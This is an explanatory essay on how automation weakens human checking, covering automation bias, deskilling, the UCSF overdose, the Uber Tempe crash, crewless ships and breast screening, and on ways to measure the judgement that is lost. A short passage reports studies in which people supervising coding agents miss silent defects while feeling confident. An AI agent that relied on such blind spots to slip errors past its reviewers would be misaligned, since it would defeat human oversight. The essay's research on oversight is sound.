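Bainbridge wrote, citing vigilance experiments, that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

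Operators lose skill more slowly than they lose attention. When experienced operators change a setting, they make few adjustments and the plant moves smoothly to the new level, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. A skilled operator who has spent a long time monitoring may be a beginner again. They then have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which usually takes more skill than normal running. They may also not know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

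"Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. If so, an automated system may be safest in its first years, when managers are deciding whether it works. Researchers have since looked for deskilling among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance.

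Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. A controller may keep correcting a slow drift until it can correct no further, so the operator sees no trend until it is too late to stop the drift. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible.

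Her most pessimistic argument is that when designers use a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, a person who has to judge whether its decisions are acceptable has an impossible task. I think this goes too far, because a person can be worse than the machine on average and still catch errors that it misses. The pharmacist misses more errors than the classifier overall but far fewer of the unusual ones. Her argument is stronger when the person has no time to look at the case independently.

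More staff training and clearer procedures may not solve the problem. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* that training, procedures and design, like automation, can be ironic in Bainbridge's sense: they can worsen the problem they are supposed to solve.

### Relying on the machine and on each other

Even an alert person can come to rely on a machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking. A nurse who would otherwise have questioned a strange dose might give it because the system has cleared it.

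This causes a problem for the two-barrier formula, which assumes that on a case of given difficulty, a miss by one barrier doesn't affect the other. Strigini and colleagues doubted that this holds when a reader can see the software's marks. They therefore built a second model in which the reader's miss rate depends on whether the software has marked the right features. Their illustrative numbers are:

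| Cancers | Share in use | Software misses | Reader misses if software is right | Reader misses if software is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. If developers cut the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth of their current number, the reader's miss rate falls only to 18.7%, because the reader finds most easy cancers with or without help. The same cut on difficult cancers lowers the rate to 17.1%, even though they are much rarer. A developer who wanted a better accuracy score would probably start with the easy cancers.

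Automation bias could explain the difference between 40% and 90%, but so could variation within the "difficult" group. It might contain some cancers that both reader and software find and others that both miss, with neither influencing the other. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know what the reader would have decided without the software's marks.

People also rely on one another. The nurse may spend less time on orders that have already passed a check, and the invented hospital's developers might let the classifier clear more orders because the nurse will see them. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they weaken both the nurse's review and the classifier's check.

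Managers can then use up the time that automation saves. A pharmacist with fewer orders to read has more time to visit a ward or answer a nurse's question, and that spare time is a safety margin. The margin disappears if the hospital responds by cutting pharmacists or treating more patients. If prescriptions rose by a fifth and the error and miss rates stayed the same, 61 errors would reach patients instead of 51, while the hospital would record a gain in productivity.

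### Giving the operator a number

Engineers in the process industries guard against part of this problem by including the operator in their risk calculations. IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in those industries, allows them to count an operator's response to an alarm as part of a safety function. Risknowlogy's *Operators and Safety Instrumented Functions*, an article by a training company, gives the example of an oil tank that would take more than an hour to overflow after its high-level alarm sounds. If a procedure ensures that a trained operator acts within 15 minutes, the operator has plenty of time to prevent a spill.

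Analysts commonly limit the credit for such a response to a tenfold reduction in risk, which means they assume the operator will fail at least one time in ten. They are cautious because the operator has to notice the alarm, understand it and do the right thing, possibly while tired.

Suppose a tank's level control fails once every ten years. The operator fails to respond one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off valve fails one time in 100. The expected frequency of overflow is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the company removes the operator, the frequency rises to once in 1,000 years. To restore the original frequency, the company needs a valve that fails one time in 1,000, or another barrier that gives a tenfold reduction. Anyone who updates the calculation will see that a barrier is missing.

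This multiplication also assumes that the barriers fail independently. If the same level sensor sounds the alarm and closes the valve, a stuck sensor disables both barriers, and the tank will overflow more often than the calculation predicts.

Risknowlogy advises against assigning an operator a failure probability. It warns that people's performance depends on stress, experience and much else, and that an analyst can find and justify almost any number. It prefers full automation where possible, and otherwise procedures, training and regular audits. These are fair reasons to distrust a precise figure, but even a rough one prevents a company from removing the operator without accounting for the loss.

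The credit usually covers only the response to the alarm. If the same operator sometimes smells a leak while walking past the tanks, the calculation omits those detections unless an analyst has listed them separately. Removing the operator would then make the plant less safe than the new figure suggests.

### An overdose in San Francisco

In 2013 staff at a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 39 antibiotic pills when the correct dose was one. The boy, who was in hospital for a colonoscopy, had a seizure but recovered. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF, centred a book on technology in medicine on the case, and discussed the book with UCSF (2015).

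*Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2015) describes a case in which a doctor should have ordered one 160 mg tablet, but an input error changed the order to 38½ tablets. The software had alerts for dangerous orders, but it produced so many, often for trivial reasons, that clinicians regularly overrode them. It also didn't distinguish serious errors from minor ones. The doctor confirmed the order and a pharmacist processed it.

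The order then went to a robot. *The Robot*, a chapter of Wachter's book, describes how technicians in one of the hospital's pharmacies filled orders by hand, pouring pills from bottles or tearing them from blister packs. The robot automated this work, and KQED's *Robots Are Now Handling Pills* says such machines count pills more accurately than trained pharmacists. According to a passage from Wachter reproduced on Rough Type, the robot collected the 38½ tablets and sent them to the boy's ward. A hospital pharmacist told Wachter that technicians only sorted the robot's packages into bins, and that the hospital had eliminated a human step.

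The robot counted the tablets correctly, but a technician who had to tear dozens of them from their packs for a single dose might have wondered whether the order was right. We can't know whether anyone would have, but automating the counting removed that chance to question the order.

WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the nurse, Brooke Levitt, thought the dose seemed like a lot. She considered asking the head nurse, but the head nurse was busy, so she scanned the barcode on the first pill instead. The system showed that the intended dose was 39 pills. She wondered whether the boy was in some kind of research programme, and gave him the pills.

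The scan checked the pills against the order, so it could catch a nurse who had picked up the wrong drug but could not catch a mistake in the order itself. It also seems to have weakened the one check that was working, Levitt's own doubts, by giving her a reason to dismiss them. The Hospitalist similarly attributes the overdose to doctors, pharmacists and nurses following the instructions in the electronic record.

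The robot and the barcode were only part of the cause, because a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved the order. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) lists other problems that the hospital's investigation found, including an overly complex ordering program, a busy and distracting pharmacy, and a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor. The older way of ordering drugs was also error-prone, so the new system may have prevented more overdoses than it caused.

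### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone.

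The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" and discarded her previous positions each time, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. The designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then held off braking for one second, because its designers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

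Uber had also removed or weakened other barriers:

| Barrier | What Uber did | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking | Disabled them while its own software was driving | To avoid possible radar interference |
| A second person in the car | Went from two operators to one in September–October 2017 | A tablet had simplified the second person's task, and Uber could run more cars |
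| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Delayed it, and didn't use it if it could only soften the impact | False alarms were the reason for the delay |

Disabling Volvo's system probably made the crash more likely or more severe. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, recreated the crash with a standard Volvo of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber's software, which had replaced Volvo's system, was in some respects worse at avoiding collisions.

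The second person's stated task had been to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made this easier and gave the task to the person in the driver's seat. According to Fortune (2019), the change came less than five months before the crash, and other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people. The NTSB concluded that the change from two operators to one gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard.

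The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had placed her phone. A colleague in the next seat would have made it harder for her to watch television, though we can't be sure this would have prevented the crash, since a second person working on a laptop might also have missed the pedestrian. After the crash, Uber restored the second person and made watching the road and the software part of that person's job.

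The designers relied on the operator to handle emergencies, and the operator seems to have relied on the software to drive. Uber's cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, which may have made relying on each other seem reasonable to both. But operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them to expect it. If operators had been handling some of those encounters, the earlier trips tested the software and operators together and didn't show how the software would perform if an operator looked away.

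The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully when it usually works.

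Watching television at the wheel was against Uber's rules, but that doesn't rule out complacency. Someone who looked away that often while driving an ordinary car would probably have crashed or had to stop much sooner. Uber should also have expected some operators to stop watching the road, because it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year, even though it checked the videos infrequently.

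*Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) concludes that the bow-tie method, a standard safety analysis, would have missed several of the roles and causes that the NTSB later identified. In this method, analysts draw the causes of a hazard on one side, its consequences on the other, and the barriers in between. The paper attributes the gap to such analyses concentrating on technical failures, and recommends that developers also state who is responsible for what when they argue that a system is safe enough to use. It is easier to see which roles matter after an accident, but Uber could have examined the second person's role before removing it.

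### When adding a machine helps

Adding a machine to a human check, instead of replacing the check, can make it safer. Suppose the pharmacist at the invented hospital keeps reading every order as carefully as before, and the classifier also examines them all. The pharmacist's misses are uncorrelated with the classifier's, so in this case we can multiply their average miss rates (0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008). Eight of the 1,000 errors get past both, and the nurse catches about three of those, so the number reaching patients falls from 30 to about five.

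The classifier would help less if its misses were correlated with the pharmacist's, but it would still help if it caught some errors the pharmacist missed and didn't make people less careful. The second condition is harder to meet. Still, if the nurse's check stayed the same, the pharmacist's miss rate would have to rise from 10% to about 59% before as many errors reached patients as without the classifier. The main difficulty is that the hospital would be paying for a classifier without saving any of the pharmacist's time.

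If the hospital wants to save that time, it could look for a classifier with different weaknesses. Suppose another one missed 12% of ordinary errors but only 2% of unusual ones. It would miss 110 errors in total, more than either the pharmacist or the first classifier. But the nurse is good at catching ordinary errors, so only 28.5 would reach patients, slightly fewer than the 30 under the old arrangement. A hospital that compared the two classifiers only by total misses would choose the first, even though it would let more errors reach patients. Strigini and colleagues make the same point about breast screening, where software that is especially good at finding the cancers people miss could be very useful even if it is much worse at finding most others.

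## How can the loss of human judgement be measured?

To predict that its classifier would let more errors reach patients, the invented hospital needed to know which errors the pharmacist, the classifier and the nurse each tend to miss. It had to collect this information deliberately, and could collect some of it only while people still did the work.

### Three kinds of loss

Three different things can get worse when a machine takes over a judgement:

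- Lost catches are errors that the person would have caught and the machine misses.
- Weaker checking is the amount by which the people who remain do worse with the machine present, for instance because of automation bias.
- Deskilling is the amount by which people do worse without the machine after they have used it for a long time.

Catches are lost from the day the machine takes over. Checking may weaken over weeks or months as people come to trust the machine, and deskilling may take years to appear. At the hypothetical hospital, the earlier rise in the nurse's miss rate would let about nine more errors a year reach patients. Deskilling would be barely noticeable while the classifier worked. But if the classifier failed for a month and pharmacists missed 15% of errors instead of their earlier 10%, about four more errors would get past them that month.

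No single study design measures all three well. These are the main options:

| Design | What it mainly estimates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison on the same cases | Lost catches, and the machine's extra catches | Experts' time to establish the right answers |
| Shadow running | The same, on live cases | Paying for the person and the machine at once |
| Seeded tests | Weaker checking | Making realistic errors and keeping them harmless |
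| Review of past accidents | What people do once something has gone wrong | Analysts' time, which is modest if good reports exist |
| Tests with the machine off | Deskilling | Doing without the machine's help during the test |

### Giving both the same orders

In a paired comparison, the person and the machine judge the same cases without seeing each other's answers. The analyst then counts how many errors both caught, only one caught, and neither caught, with separate counts for easy and difficult cases.

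The numbers below come from applying the earlier miss rates to the 1,000 errors at the invented hospital, assuming that the pharmacist's and the classifier's misses are independent within each kind of error. For example, the pharmacist catches 900 × 0.90 × 0.02 = 16.2 ordinary errors that the classifier misses.

| Who catches the error | Ordinary (900) | Unusual (100) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
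| Both | 793.8 | 34.2 | 828 |
| Only the pharmacist | 16.2 | 55.8 | 72 |
| Only the classifier | 88.2 | 3.8 | 92 |
| Neither | 1.8 | 6.2 | 8 |

A unique catch is an error that the pharmacist catches and the classifier misses, or the reverse. By replacing the pharmacist with the classifier, the hospital loses 72 unique catches and gains 92, a net gain of 20. But about 56 of the 72 are unusual errors, which the nurse usually misses, while almost all of the 92 are ordinary errors, which the nurse usually catches. About 46 of the 72 errors therefore reach patients, and the classifier's unique catches keep only about 25 errors from reaching them. The number of errors that reach patients thus rises by 21, from 30 to 51.

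Splitting the cases by kind of error also makes the statistics clearer. There were 88 unique catches against 16 for ordinary errors and 4 against 56 for unusual ones, and both differences are far too large to be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the net gain of 20 runs from about −5 to 45, so a hospital that looked only at the total might decide that the pharmacist and the classifier performed about equally well.

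The analyst should define the difficult cases before seeing the results, or "difficult" can come to mean whatever the machine missed. For the hospital, a sensible definition would be the errors that nurses find hard to catch, since the nurse is the next barrier.

The choice of cases can badly bias the comparison. If the hospital takes its errors from pharmacists' own reports, it will have only errors that pharmacists caught, and pharmacists will seem never to miss any. The set also needs plenty of correct orders, because a classifier that flagged everything would catch every error. A pharmacist reading stored orders in a quiet room is probably more attentive than usual, so the test may overstate what pharmacists notice on the page. The pharmacist also can't phone the doctor, so the test may understate what pharmacists find out by asking.

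### Running the machine without showing anyone

Shadow running makes the comparison during live work. The machine processes each new case while people decide without seeing its output, and reviewers compare the two later. In the 2026 study *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists and other clinicians could not see the AI's findings. The researchers used the results of the shadow run to choose the AI's settings and prepare safety documents.

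Medical researchers also call this a silent trial. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends it as a way to learn how a model performs when conditions differ naturally from those it was trained on, without affecting anyone's care. The cases arrive in their real proportions, and the pharmacist works with the usual interruptions and can phone the doctor.

Reviewers tend to concentrate on disagreements, though. When the pharmacist and the classifier both pass an order, nobody may look at it again, so the errors that both miss stay hidden. This doesn't affect the count of unique catches, but it makes both miss rates look lower than they are.

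Shadow running can't measure weaker checking, because nobody sees the output and so nobody can rely on it. The chest X-ray study described this as an advantage because hiding the output removed the risk of automation bias during the trial, but the risk returns when the hospital switches the display on.

The hospital also has to decide what to do if the classifier flags a dangerous order that the pharmacist has just released. Someone should be able to stop the order. Doing so won't affect the comparison if the system has already recorded the pharmacist's decision.

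The length of the trial limits what it can reveal. A three-month trial at the invented hospital would be expected to include about 25 unusual errors. The pharmacist alone would catch about 14 of them and the classifier alone about one, which is enough to reveal the classifier's weakness. But a type of error that occurs once a year on average has a 78% chance of not occurring during the trial.

There is no agreed way to measure this loss. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review of silent trials worldwide found huge variation in how researchers ran them and what they measured. A developer who says a system has passed a silent trial should therefore also say whether anyone counted what the clinicians caught and the system missed.

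### Planting errors

A seeded test is a known error placed in the normal workflow to see whether it gets caught. An organisation can run the same tests before and after it introduces a machine to tell whether people are checking less well.

Airports use an established method called threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was fictional. The system records a hit or a miss, and European Union rules require more training for screeners whose hit rate is too low.

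The method is widely used, but there was little evidence on whether it measures what it should. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.

The first question was how many tests a screener needs for a stable score. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck in the images they got. About 100 tests gave a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for comparing groups. Multiplying the number of tests by *k* changes a reliability of *r* to *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), and this formula fitted the airport's data well. So 200 tests should give about 0.82. Reaching 0.9, the ideal when a score affects someone's job, takes nearly 400.

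These numbers hold only if the images are hard enough. As average hit rates rose above 90%, most screeners scored nearly full marks and became harder to tell apart. In the last half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.7 required 189 tests. The screeners may have improved or may have come to recognise the images, and the data can't distinguish between the two.

Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through screening in their bags. Screeners who did well on projected images also tended to do well on real items. But on average, screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. The scores are therefore useful for ranking screeners or following a trend, but they overstate the share of real threats that screeners would find.

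Part of the reason may be that some images look artificial. In an earlier study, screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommended in 2005 that airports use a large library of threats representative of the real ones. The airport's data also contained no usable count of false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect score.

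Seeding errors also changes the behaviour it measures. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so projecting threats onto a few per cent of bags probably keeps screeners more alert. This is good for safety, but the miss rate is then measured on people who know they are tested often, and it may change if the organisation stops testing.

Seeding overdoses in a hospital is harder to do safely than projecting images of bombs, because a seeded overdose could reach a patient. The pharmacist's tests could use fictional patients. The nurse's tests would be expensive, because they would need a simulated ward or an observer at the bedside who is certain to stop the drug.

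### What 300 perfect tests prove

Suppose nurses catch all of 300 seeded errors. If their true miss rate were 1%, they would have only about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. In general, if nurses miss none of *n* seeded errors, the 95% upper limit on their miss rate is about 3/*n*.

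This limit applies only to errors like the seeded ones. If all 300 were doses far above the limit, the result doesn't show how often nurses would miss a permitted dose that is wrong for the patient. If 30 of the 300 were unusual errors, catching all 30 would only put the miss rate for unusual errors below about 10%. The calculation is also valid only if the tests are independent, which they aren't if the first nurse who spots a seeded error warns the rest of the ward.

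Detecting a change can take fewer tests than ruling out a small miss rate. The hospital would need about 100 seeded unusual errors before the classifier arrived and another 100 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in nurses' miss rate on such errors from 75% to 90%.

Researchers now seed errors to study how people supervise AI agents. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks missed. The researchers also recorded where people looked, what they clicked, their heart activity and how confident they felt.

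This separated how vigilant people felt from how much they visibly checked and whether they found the defect. These often didn't match, and participants missed silent defects, which give no visible warning, while feeling highly confident. A test that includes only defects with a visible warning would measure how well people respond to alarms, so an organisation needs silent defects to learn whether people look when nothing prompts them.

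Speed and confidence are also poor substitutes for accuracy when measuring human judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Why override rates mislead

Many organisations already have a measure that is easier to collect, the override rate, which is the share of the machine's decisions that people reject or change. At the invented hospital, a nurse overrides the classifier by holding an order that it cleared. A low override rate could mean that the classifier is rarely wrong, or that nurses have stopped checking.

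Imagine two other hospitals, each with 10,000 cleared orders:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the cleared orders | 20 | 100 |
| Share that nurses catch | 50% | 10% |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that reach patients | 10 | 90 |

Hospitals A and B both have an override rate of 0.1%, but nine times as many errors reach patients at B. The catch rate on seeded errors reveals the difference. If the seeded errors resemble the real ones, nurses will catch about half of them at A and a tenth at B. Dividing the 10 overrides at each hospital by its catch rate then estimates how many errors the classifier left for nurses to catch, which is 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 at A and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 at B.

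This estimate assumes that every override corrected a real error. People also override correct decisions, so someone has to examine the overrides before counting them. A high correction rate doesn't prove that reviewers are checking well, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) advises organisations to also read individual cases and look at the reasons for rejections and the time reviewers spend.

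Several laboratory measures of how people use AI advice do not take account of whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, some of which measured how often people agreed with the AI, or how often they changed their answer after seeing its advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a related measure, the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. If a pharmacist would give 100 mg, the machine suggests 200 mg and the pharmacist settles on 150 mg, the weight is 0.5.

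Most of the 22 experiments therefore recorded each person's answer before showing the AI's, then let the person revise it. This makes two better measures possible:

- Relative self-reliance: when the person was right and the AI wrong, how often did the person keep the right answer?
- Relative AI reliance: when the person was wrong and the AI right, how often did the person switch to the right answer?

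These two situations correspond to the pharmacist's 72 unique catches and the classifier's 92. Suppose the pharmacist judged every order, then saw the classifier's output, and kept the right answer in 54 of the 72 cases and switched to it in 69 of the 92. Both measures would be 75%. Adding the 828 errors that both catch gives 951 caught out of 1,000, compared with 900 for the pharmacist alone and 920 for the classifier alone.

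The results of these experiments are hard to apply to a hospital, because 20 of the 22 used people without relevant expertise and seven used a simulated AI. The method may also make people rely on the machine less than they would in ordinary use, because having to commit to an answer makes them think about the case first. In the review, interventions that force people to think in this way tended to improve reliance. A hospital could use the method on a sample of cases, but it should expect somewhat better results than in everyday work.

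If an organisation can't measure how well people review a machine's work, it should at least state what it assumes. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to qualify AI agents for business use, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state as an assumption. If the invented hospital had recorded its unmeasured assumption that the pharmacist corrects 100% of errors in flagged orders, someone might have questioned it.

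### A hundred ship accidents with nobody on board

Human operators make some of their contributions to safety only after something has gone badly wrong. Such failures are too rare to observe and often too dangerous to cause on purpose. An analyst can instead go through accident reports and ask what would have happened without an operator.

In *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017) re-examined 100 ship accidents as if each ship had no crew and sailed itself until its systems detected a problem that needed an operator on shore. They asked whether each accident would have been more or less likely and, if it had still happened, whether the consequences would have been worse or milder.

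To judge likelihood, they sorted the causes in each report into 21 categories and decided how having no crew would affect each category. They treated equipment faults as more likely on a crewless ship, because nobody on board could maintain or adjust the machinery. They treated poor planning as less likely, because the ship's systems and people on shore could check the plan. If an accident had some causes that would become more likely and others that would become less likely, they went by the direct cause.

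They judged the consequences worse if, for instance, the crew had needed to inspect enclosed spaces, rearrange equipment by hand or rescue people from another ship. They judged the consequences milder if people had died or been badly hurt, or if the crew's presence had limited what could be done. On some burning ships, for example, the crew had delayed flooding a space with carbon dioxide because someone was missing.

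One case was a fire on the container ship Charlotte Maersk in 2010. A chemical overheated in the sun and exploded, although its stowage complied with the rules of the time. A crewless ship could have carried the same container, so the researchers judged that a fire would have been just as likely. But the crew rigged hoses, released carbon dioxide into the holds below the fire and opened containers to put out small fires inside them. With help from support ships and a firefighting aircraft, they brought the fire under control after more than 24 hours. The researchers thought this would have been nearly impossible to do remotely, and judged that the consequences would have been worse without a crew.

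Their results by type of accident add up roughly as follows, with some of the smaller numbers obtained by subtraction:

| Type of accident | Number | Less likely without a crew | More likely | Worse consequences | Milder consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 18 | 1 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 16 | 5 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
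| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 47 | 16 | 51 | 12 |

Crews caused many of these accidents and also limited the damage in many, often the same ones. An analyst who looked only at causes would have seen a strong case for removing the crew. The review also found contributions that a list of duties could easily omit. In one of the cargo accidents, the crew could act only because they smelled something, and the German inventory of train drivers' work left out smell.

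The numbers depend heavily on the researchers' rules, which they acknowledge make it easier to assign worse consequences than milder ones. They rate about 10% of their results as highly uncertain and only 30% as fairly certain. Groundings and collisions also made up 52% of their sample but 73% of accidents worldwide. Reweighting the table to match the worldwide proportions would raise the share of accidents that are less likely without a crew from 47% to about 60%, and leave the share with worse consequences at about half.

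A larger bias, familiar from aviation, is that the reports leave out the disasters that crews averted. Wróbel and colleagues say that data on these are not public. The likelihood columns therefore count crews' mistakes but few of their successes, and they omit any new kinds of accident that crewless ships might have. So the comparison of 47 with 16 is not a forecast that crewless ships would have fewer accidents. The judgements about consequences are somewhat more reliable, because reports usually describe what the crew did after the accident began.

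### Switching the machine off

Researchers measure deskilling by testing people without the machine, ideally before they first use it and again after long use. The most direct evidence so far comes from colonoscopy, because AI can mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen and is easy to turn off.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each phase. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Comparing the first two phases gives the effect of having the AI present, and comparing the first with the last gives the change in unaided skill.

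The study found no deskilling, but it could have missed a modest amount. The researchers planned for 688 examinations per phase in each of two groups, experienced and inexperienced doctors, to detect a change in the detection rate from 30% to 35%. By the usual formula, that gives an 80% chance of detecting such a change if the groups are pooled, but only about a 50% chance within one group. In the last phase, the inexperienced group did only 476 examinations, and three of its seven doctors did 25 or fewer each. The confidence interval for that group includes a fall in the detection rate from 32% to about 27%.

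Learning could also hide deskilling. The inexperienced doctors gained practice during the study, so if their unaided performance stayed the same, they may have learned less than they would have without the AI. To find out, researchers would need to compare them with similar doctors who never used it. Also, 100 examinations with the AI may be too few to show the effect of several years of use.

An earlier Polish study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before four centres introduced it with those in the three months after, and found that doctors detected fewer growths in the later period. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that seasonal variation, other trends over time or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the difference. Doctors who can choose when to use the AI may also turn it off for a particular kind of patient. The Norwegian researchers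 reduced this last problem by removing the AI for a whole phase.

If the machine helps patients, they lose that help during a test with the machine off. Testing staff on stored cases or in a simulator avoids this, but they may behave differently than they would with real patients. Staff who know the date of a test may also practise for it, so a hospital learns more from unannounced tests, but it needs to be ready to stop any errors they reveal.

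### What resists measurement

Rare improvisation, like that of the crew on United flight 232, is hard to measure with any of the five designs, because organisations seldom know in advance what to test. An organisation can learn something by giving people and machines unfamiliar problems in simulations and seeing how they fail. But it can't turn the results into a rate, because it doesn't know which problems will arise or how often.

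Warnings to colleagues are hard to measure because their benefit appears in someone else's work, often as an accident that doesn't happen. The invented hospital could count the pharmacist's notes and phone calls, but the count wouldn't measure their value, because one note might prevent a death while the next fifty change nothing. A simulated ward could give the notes to some nurses and not others, then compare what they do. That would work for a note about how fast to give a drug, but it would be much harder for a warning that leads a ward to change its habits over several months.

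Of these, the baseline is the easiest to preserve and the most often lost. Five years after adopting the classifier, the hospital can't find out what its pharmacists would have caught in the orders they no longer read. It could ask them to read some of those orders, but their skills, the drugs and the patients may all have changed. Sending a random 2% of cleared orders back to a pharmacist from the start might help pharmacists keep in practice. But the classifier misses only 80 errors a year, so the sample would contain, on average, fewer than two of them.

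A better way is to introduce the machine one ward at a time, in random order. Until the last ward gets it, the wards still waiting show what would have happened without it. This requires little more than a delay, but the wards need to be similar enough to compare, and pharmacists who work on several of them will carry habits from one to another.

### What to record before deployment

The hospital should collect its baseline before staff see any of the machine's output, because even a short pilot can change how they check. For the invented pharmacist, the record would include:

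- a representative set of orders with the pharmacist's decision and reasons, the right answer as later established, and the kind of any error, stored so that the hospital can test future versions of the classifier on the same cases;
- what the pharmacist and the nurse each catch and miss on seeded errors, including unusual ones, with their false alarms;
- how many orders of each kind the wards send, so that a change in the mix doesn't look like a change in performance;
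- how long each check takes, and how much time the pharmacist has left for questions;
- a sample of phone calls, notes and warnings, with who received them and what that person did next;
- accounts of errors that people caught late or by luck;
- the hospital's assumptions about how well people will check the machine's work, with a date for testing each one.

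## What have studies found in hospitals and software teams?

Researchers who study real workplaces rarely have figures as complete as the invented hospital's. They usually measure either how well people and a machine do together or how well people do without the machine. Some of the most informative studies come from breast screening, colonoscopy and software development, and their results seem at first to conflict.

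### One reader instead of two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). Double reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023). But it takes a lot of radiologists' time, and many countries have a shortage of radiologists.

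Lång and her colleagues ran MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden, to see whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. In 2021 and 2022 they assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score. For mammograms that scored 8 or more, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the image without the marks.

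The software therefore replaced the second reader for about 93% of the women. The second reader had provided another check, though not a fully independent one, because second readers in this region can see the first reader's decision. Readers could also send a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists reviewed it and decided together whether to call the woman back for tests. The trial kept these meetings, and about the same share of cases went to them in both groups (3.8% with AI and 3.7% without). But when a mammogram has only one reader, a disagreement between readers cannot prompt a meeting.

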